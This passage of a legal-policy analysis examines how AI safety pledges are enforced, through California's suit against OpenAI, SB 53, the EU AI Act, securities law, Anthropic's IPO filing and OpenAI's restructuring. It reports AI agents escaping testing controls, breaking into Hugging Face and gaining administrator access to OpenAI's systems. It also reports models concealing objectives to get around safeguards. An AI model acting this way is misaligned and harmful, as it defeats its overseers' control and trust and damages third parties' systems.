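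Another allegation concerns incidents that OpenAI did not disclose. It acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Whether the omission was deceptive depends largely on whether OpenAI presented the 27 as a full account and whether the others were serious enough to change a reasonable reader's view of the company.

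California is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the UCL. As with Facebook, the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each. A similar count for statements that reached millions of ChatGPT users could produce a very large penalty.

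Pusateri responded that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The point about other labs is a stronger argument that the suit is unfair than that OpenAI didn't deceive consumers, since its statements could be misleading even if its rivals had the same problem. The later reports may help OpenAI argue for lower penalties, but they cannot make its earlier statements true. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

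The public nuisance claim may matter more for safety than the deception claim. If a court finds OpenAI's statements misleading, it can order the company to stop making them, and OpenAI could comply by describing its testing more modestly. To win on nuisance, the state has to show that the testing itself interferes with rights the public shares, regardless of what OpenAI said about it. The court could then order OpenAI to change how it tests.

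## What changes when a law requires developers to follow their own policies?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it unlawful for a large AI developer to break its own safety framework. The developer still writes the framework, but it no longer has the final say on what the words mean, because the state's attorney general can take an alleged breach to court.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new bill would build on their "trust, but verify" approach. The Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. SB 53 therefore mostly requires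 what several companies were already doing.

### What the statute requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but do not need a framework.

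The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

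A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

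The developer must review the framework every year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. This deadline is looser than the one in Anthropic's policy, which requires publication by the day a change takes effect. Read literally, the law might let a developer weaken its framework on 1 June, release a model under the new terms on 2 June and tell the public at the end of the month. The attorney general could reply that the duty is to follow the published framework, so a change does not count until it is published.

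When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also confidentially send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This makes SB 53 more forgiving than the FTC's deception rule, under which good faith is no defence.

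However, the exception applies only to statements. If a developer honestly misreads a clause in its framework, skips a safeguard, and announces that it has complied, the exception may protect the announcement but does not excuse the missing safeguard. So in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer's sincere belief about what it had meant would not be a complete defence, though it might reduce the penalty.

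The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the framework rules cover. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a release that breaks one clause for 100 days could arguably be one violation or 100. The section on penalties also does not provide for a court order to stop a release.

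Private parties have fewer legal options. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Others who have lost money or property might try to use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in a UCL claim. California courts have often allowed UCL claims based on statutes that give private parties no right to sue, and SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws. But nobody seems to have tested the argument.

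### What the developer still decides

SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable without setting a minimum for what it must promise.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how it defines and assesses them | How high to set them |
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them, and then do so | Which ones to use and when they are good enough |
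| Outside assessment | Describe its approach, and disclose outsiders' role in each release | Whether to use outsiders at all |
| Holding back a model | Describe how it reviews risks before release or extensive internal use | Whether any result would make it stop |
| Amendments | Publish them with a justification | Whether to weaken the framework, and when |

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an advocacy group, accepts that developers have most of the expertise but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, in effect replies that the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

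AEI's argument is a good reason not to write a list of tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no minimum at all. A legislature could, for example, require outside testing and let the testers choose the tests. California considered a similar requirement. An earlier draft of its law, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended, would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, but the final law has no such requirement.

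Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

### Does the law reward vague drafting?

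Suppose two developers each release a model without outside testing. The first developer's framework reads, "An outside laboratory will test every model before release." The second's reads, "We consider outside testing where appropriate." The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they did the same thing. The first developer's lawyer would advise it to adopt the second's wording.

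The content requirements only partly prevent this. The second developer has described its approach to outside assessment, though the description is not very informative. A framework that was vague throughout would be harder to defend, because the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a general statement of good intentions would not easily fit that definition. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. However, a developer could argue that a court should not fine it for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear, and judges tend to take that argument seriously in cases involving penalties.

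The reporting rules do more, because they require the second developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved when it releases its model. In this case, it must disclose that they were not involved. So although the law may reward a company for making vague commitments, it also makes it harder for the company to be vague about what it has done.

The duty to explain changes mainly protects what companies have already written. A developer that wanted to replace the first sentence with the second would have to publish a justification, which journalists and rivals would read. But nobody has to approve the justification, and a company that starts with vague wording never has to write one. The duty could also make companies more reluctant to add a firm commitment, since they would have to justify removing it later.

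Developers can also keep their firmer commitments in a separate document, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but this may give them only limited protection. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, so the attorney general could argue that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is part of the company's legal framework. OpenAI's description of that document as "the foundation of our approach" would support the argument. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer publishes about managing catastrophic risk, including claims about a policy it considers voluntary.

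There is not yet much evidence on whether the law has made frameworks vaguer. The clause in OpenAI's statutory document about using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" is the kind of wording critics would predict. But many frameworks were full of such phrases before SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues found in 2025.

### Why the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the incident even though the state's position was that it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

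The definition explains why. An incident counts if it is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

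There were no reports that the attack injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer to applying, because the models got past OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to elicit hacking, not an escape. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a deceptive technique against the developer. If the models had also falsified their logs to hide their actions, the state might have had to reach a different conclusion.

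*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside both the disclosure rules and the enforcement rules. The claim about enforcement seems too broad, because the duty to follow a framework does not depend on whether a reportable incident has occurred. If OpenAI's framework required it to isolate or monitor its tests in a particular way and it did not, that could be a violation even if the models had never gotten outside OpenAI's own systems.

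According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill might well have applied, because it would have required reports, before any harm occurred, of some autonomous behaviour that increased the risk of serious harm.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined the incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

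Unlike most of SB 53, this rule would require a developer to monitor its models even if its framework did not mention monitoring. The definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would apparently not cover another incident that the California Attorney General alleges, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own systems, because that incident involved no third party. The separate request for stronger cybersecurity might address that kind of incident.

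OpenAI may have had more than one motive for requesting regulation. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb the costs. OpenAI described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for a safeguard has an interest in making its rivals pay too, but that doesn't make the safeguard a bad idea.

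### Has California enforced SB 53?

No one appears to have sued for penalties under SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

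The front page of Bonta's November complaint cites only older laws, not SB 53. Those laws have some advantages for the state. A court can order changes in how OpenAI operates, and the state does not have to connect a misleading statement to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. One of them is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), so the state could still bring a violation of SB 53 into the case as an unlawful practice.

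The investigation has also exposed a practical weakness in SB 53, which gives the state no inspectors and no specific right to examine a developer's systems. An attorney general who suspects a breach must get evidence through the same slow process as in any other investigation. The state alleges, but has not proved, that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

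### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the latter as Senate Bill 315. AEI says all three laws are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and implement frameworks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's law. Both laws use a $500 million revenue threshold and rely on the state attorney general to sue, but New York's is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office within its financial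 regulator to oversee developers, which could give the state staff who already know the frameworks when a dispute begins.

A developer will probably use much the same framework in all three states. This gives it no reason to promise more, since a broken promise could cost it more if more than one attorney general sues, and the officials might disagree about what an ambiguous clause means.

### The European Union

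The EU's AI Act instead puts the main duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the law itself. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can designate models trained with less computation case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, even if the developer's own policy doesn't mention testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

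The Act does not specify how to do these things, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies may sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they are complying with the Act. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance in some other way.

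Like SB 53, the safety chapter requires a framework, but its requirements are more detailed. A signatory has to define measurable risk tiers and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must consider in particular the four categories of risk in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses for both California and the EU. The risk tiers that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out of its system cards seem to come from the European Code. The Code's detail may therefore partly offset the incentive that California's law gives companies to write vague frameworks, at least for companies that use one document in both places.

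The Code also calls on developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days. The break-in at Hugging Face looks much closer to that description than to anything in SB 53's definition.

Signatories still decide how much risk they will accept, but the Commission's AI Office does not have to agree with them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines and has the final say on them.

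The Commission's powers are much stronger than California's, though it does not appear to have fined a frontier developer yet. Signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

### How detailed should frameworks be, and who should check them?

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long report on putting SB 53 into practice. It supports having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The reasoning is that if governments regulate before they have enough evidence, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that forces companies to produce evidence is supposed to make later rules better.

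Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the first choices California has to make, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The statute leaves the level of detail open. More detail would make breaches easier to identify, but it could also tie companies to tests that soon become outdated.

On verification, they conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. That seems right, and the need may be greater than the phrase "trust but verify" implies, because SB 53 so far relies heavily on trust. Companies write the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives, and although the attorney general can sue, nobody has the routine job of checking a summary against the underlying tests.

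Legislators returned to the subject in August 2026, when they sent Newsom a bill to create a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to help check AI safety claims, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is probably the shortage of independent experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services.

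### Could federal law override all this?

Congress could override the state laws, but it does not appear to have done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs either a statute from Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. No court seems to have blocked SB 53. The voluntary Accord of September 2026 does not affect the state laws.

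SB 53 already defers to federal rules and contracts in some cases. If a federal rule on reporting incidents is at least as strict as SB 53's, California can let developers follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it then counts as a violation of SB 53. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency that bought a model for secret work could perhaps use this exception to keep some information out of a public report without a new statute.

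OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the basis of a national standard, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (凤凰网, 2026). This could preserve the duty to follow a published framework. A federal law that only cancelled the state rules would remove that duty and make American developers' frameworks voluntary again, except where a company had made the same commitments to European regulators.

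## Can investors, boards or charity regulators enforce a safety promise?

Shareholders, directors and charity regulators have some power over an AI developer even without SB 53 or any other AI law. Lawmakers and courts developed these powers mainly to protect investors' money and charitable assets, so the powers protect the public from dangerous models only indirectly.

| Who may act | What they must show | What a court can order |
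|---|---|---|
| Investors who bought shares in a public offering | The offering document was materially false or misleading | Damages for a fall below the offer price |
| Other investors | A materially false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that caused them a loss | Damages |
| Shareholders with a large enough stake in a Delaware public benefit corporation | The directors did not balance the interests that the law tells them to weigh | Mostly orders about the decision, since damages are rare |
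| A state attorney general who supervises a charity | The charity departed from its purpose or misused its assets | Orders to comply, return assets or remove directors |

### Safety claims that mislead investors

Most investor lawsuits use the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A misleading statement is material under that act if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Investors do not have to prove they read it, because courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has told the public.

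The Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public. Under section 11, buyers don't have to show that the company knew a statement was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also sue under both acts without showing that anyone lost money.

Materiality may be easier to prove here than in consumer law. Investors have a direct reason to care how a developer runs its internal tests, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face can lead to lawsuits, delays and lost customers.

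General statements are still hard to sue over. Mark Hurd resigned as Hewlett-Packard's chief executive in 2010, after an investigation into a sexual harassment complaint found he had broken the company's code of conduct. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that the published code had misled investors about how the company's leaders behaved. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. It called such codes "inherently aspirational" because they describe how staff should behave and do not assert that everyone does.

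The court also pointed out that listed companies have to publish codes of this kind. A developer could make a similar argument about its safety framework, now that SB 53 requires one. But a framework describes specific tests and thresholds, and the developer has a legal duty to follow it, so it reads less like an aspiration.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had told them it had policies and procedures to comply with the rules that applied to it. In 2016 federal officials barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious failings, and its shares fell. Another appeals court dismissed the suit as a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". Cigna's statements were generic, and it had also warned that the rules were complex and changeable. AI developers often describe their field in much the same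 way.

Massey Energy, a coal company, had been more specific. It told investors that its mines were safer than average and published the rate of injuries that kept miners off work. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Investors alleged that the injury rates were false, and in 2012 a federal judge let their case go ahead. The company's new owner settled for $265 million.

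Prosecutors had less success with a less definite statement, Massey's claim to investors after the explosion that "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". A jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of the charges over that statement. Criminal cases require a higher standard of proof, but the word "strive" may also have helped him.

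BP told investors that it was introducing a new system for managing safety across its operations. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, investors sued, alleging that the system did not cover rigs that BP leased from contractors, such as this one. A federal judge in Houston dismissed many of their claims but allowed some about the safety system to proceed. By the same reasoning, investors could have a claim against an AI developer if it told them that its safety framework covered all its models when the framework exempted research prototypes.

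The Massey and BP rulings did not establish that either company had deceived anyone, because the judges were deciding only whether the cases could continue. Investors who bought BP shares before the spill failed to get permission to sue as a class. An appeals court noted that some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. About 90 of the document's roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In those pages, the company describes its safeguards as "incomplete" and says they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

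In further warnings quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine its safety research, because the models do a growing share of that work.

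These warnings protect Anthropic as well as inform investors. Someone who bought shares after reading that the safeguards had already failed can hardly complain that the company hid the possibility. The words "have been" matter because a company can be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a risk. Facebook had warned its investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and in 2023 an appeals court let a lawsuit proceed because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had allegedly already misused it. Anthropic seems to have avoided that mistake. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reported that the company also disclosed that some of its models had escaped testing and that the FTC had an open inquiry.

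Anthropic also left itself free to set its own pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing development only if the whole industry does. On this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An investor would struggle to find a promise to pause in the filing.

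A later change to the Responsible Scaling Policy would not make the prospectus false either, because section 11 concerns whether a registration statement was accurate when it took effect. Anthropic had also revised the policy so often that investors had good reason to expect more changes. They would have a better claim if the company had secretly decided on a change before selling the shares, or had told them it was following the policy when it wasn't.

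Amodei was less guarded when trading began on 19 November. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, and that the company "will not bend to either business nor political pressure".

Federal law protects listed companies from private lawsuits over many of their predictions, but not over those made in connection with an initial public offering, which might include predictions in a speech on the first day of trading. Even without that protection, an investor who sued over a rushed release would probably have to prove that Amodei did not mean the promise or knew it was already untrue. That would be difficult because the promise depends on Anthropic's own confidence in its models.

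Investors who won a claim would receive money, and only if the share price had fallen. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose its prospectus had falsely stated that outsiders test every model before release, and the price had dropped to $60 by the time investors sued. Investors who had bought in the offering and kept their shares could claim up to $23 a share under section 11. For all 980 million shares, that comes to about $22.5 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes.

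This is a far larger threat than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. But if the price were still above $83, the investors could claim nothing under section 11, no matter how many tests Anthropic had skipped. In either case, the court would not order the company to run the tests.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The objection seems to fairly describe what securities law leaves out, since a person harmed by a model has no claim under that law unless they also traded the shares.

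Investors can also put pressure on a company without suing. Before the filing, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to postpone the offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to Amodei with her own concerns. Anthropic went ahead with the offering and raised $81.3 billion, and the shares rose 17% on their first day.

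### What directors have to weigh

Shareholders who dislike a company's approach to safety can usually try to vote out its directors, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little chance of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on the other directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

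Another option is to sue the directors for neglecting their duties. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

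Delaware law makes this duty hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which is easy for a pension fund but not for most individuals. People affected by the company's conduct cannot sue on this basis, because directors owe them no duty under the statute.

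Directors also meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose a board reads a worrying report on a new model and hears from safety staff who want to delay it. The board approves the release anyway, because it thinks a careful company has to stay at the frontier to have any influence. A court would very probably uphold that decision, even if it broke a published pledge and the judge would have chosen differently. The law requires directors to weigh profit against public benefit but does not specify how much weight to give each.

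Directors have less protection if they ignore safety altogether. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar failure would be difficult to prove against a developer whose board has a safety committee and receives regular reports.

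Directors of Delaware companies may not knowingly have the company break the law, even for profit. If a board knowingly approved a release that violated the framework SB 53 requires the company to have, a shareholder might be able to sue the directors on the company's behalf for the resulting losses. Those losses could be much larger than the state's penalty, but nobody seems to have brought such a case.

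A company can also give up its public benefit status. Musk's xAI, which was a benefit corporation under Nevada law, did so in 2024.

### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI made more specific promises about safety in October 2025 because it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. It had started as a charity, which cannot simply hand its assets to investors. Under the restructuring, its business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26%. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

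Several of OpenAI's undertakings concern safety:

- When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, and may observe the latter's meetings.
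- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first undertaking departs from the usual rule for public benefit corporations because it removes shareholders' profits from the interests directors must weigh. In practice, it may be less restrictive than it appears, since a director who believes that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals could honestly conclude that a quick release serves the mission. It is also unclear whether some decisions, such as setting a launch date, are safety matters or commercial ones.

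The second undertaking gives the committee a power but no duty to use it, so the committee could approve every model without breaching it. Most of the undertakings likewise specify who decides and what they may consider, but not which models OpenAI should hold back. A breach would be easiest to prove if the company released a model that the committee had blocked, or excluded the committee's chair from a meeting.

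Enforcement is mainly up to the two attorneys general. They could sue to enforce the undertakings or use their general powers over charities. If they won, a court could order OpenAI to comply, or remove Foundation directors who had seriously neglected the charity's purpose. Users and outside researchers generally cannot bring such a case. The attorneys general could not use these powers in the same way against Anthropic, because no charity controls it.

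Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the undertakings. Bonta's suit about the Hugging Face attack relies on consumer and public nuisance law, so the state can win without proving that anyone neglected the mission.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a donor to OpenAI, tried to enforce its founding promises in a lawsuit filed in 2024. He helped start the organisation in 2015 and gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk alleged that OpenAI was supposed to remain a nonprofit working for the good of humanity, but that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned it into a money-making business without his knowledge.

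Two claims reached the jury. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that the donations came with a binding charitable purpose that the defendants had violated. The second, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had unfairly profited from the gifts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) indicates how much money was involved.

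On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the first claim and two for the second, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. The jury found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

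The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims "as untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that she had earlier refused to end the case on this ground because Musk had presented a different timeline.

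Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", but the verdict form covered only the time limits, as The Decoder pointed out. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, but the jury did not find that either. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's founders had made an enforceable promise, whether the donations created a trust, or whether the restructuring broke it. The jury also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

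Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which does not appear to have ruled yet. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal might be hard to win, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. If Musk won, the most likely result would be another trial, so a ruling on the founding promises could still be years away.

The time limit is a particular problem when an organisation abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and restructured in 2025. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have too little evidence of a breach, but one who waits may miss the deadline. California's attorney general has more time, because state law allows ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

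## What became of voluntary commitments in other industries?

No court has yet decided whether an AI developer broke a safety pledge. But companies in older industries have made voluntary commitments for decades, and researchers and judges have examined some of the results. The five cases here range from a code of conduct that nobody enforced to a patent pledge that cost one company $14.5 million.

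### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered, and a careful company could do little about it alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

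The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time of the study.

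To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the emissions that American factories must report by law. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

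Members tended to pollute more than similar non-members when the programme began. In the simpler statistical models, they also improved more slowly afterwards, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They found no evidence that membership improved companies' performance, and were cautious about concluding that it made it worse. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to an impressive trend even though its members had improved no faster than non-members.

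The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered more than emissions. Later evidence is more favourable, and suggests that plants in the programme had considerably fewer accidents than similar plants outside it. That result may be more relevant to AI, where accidents are a large part of the worry.

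### The 33/50 programme

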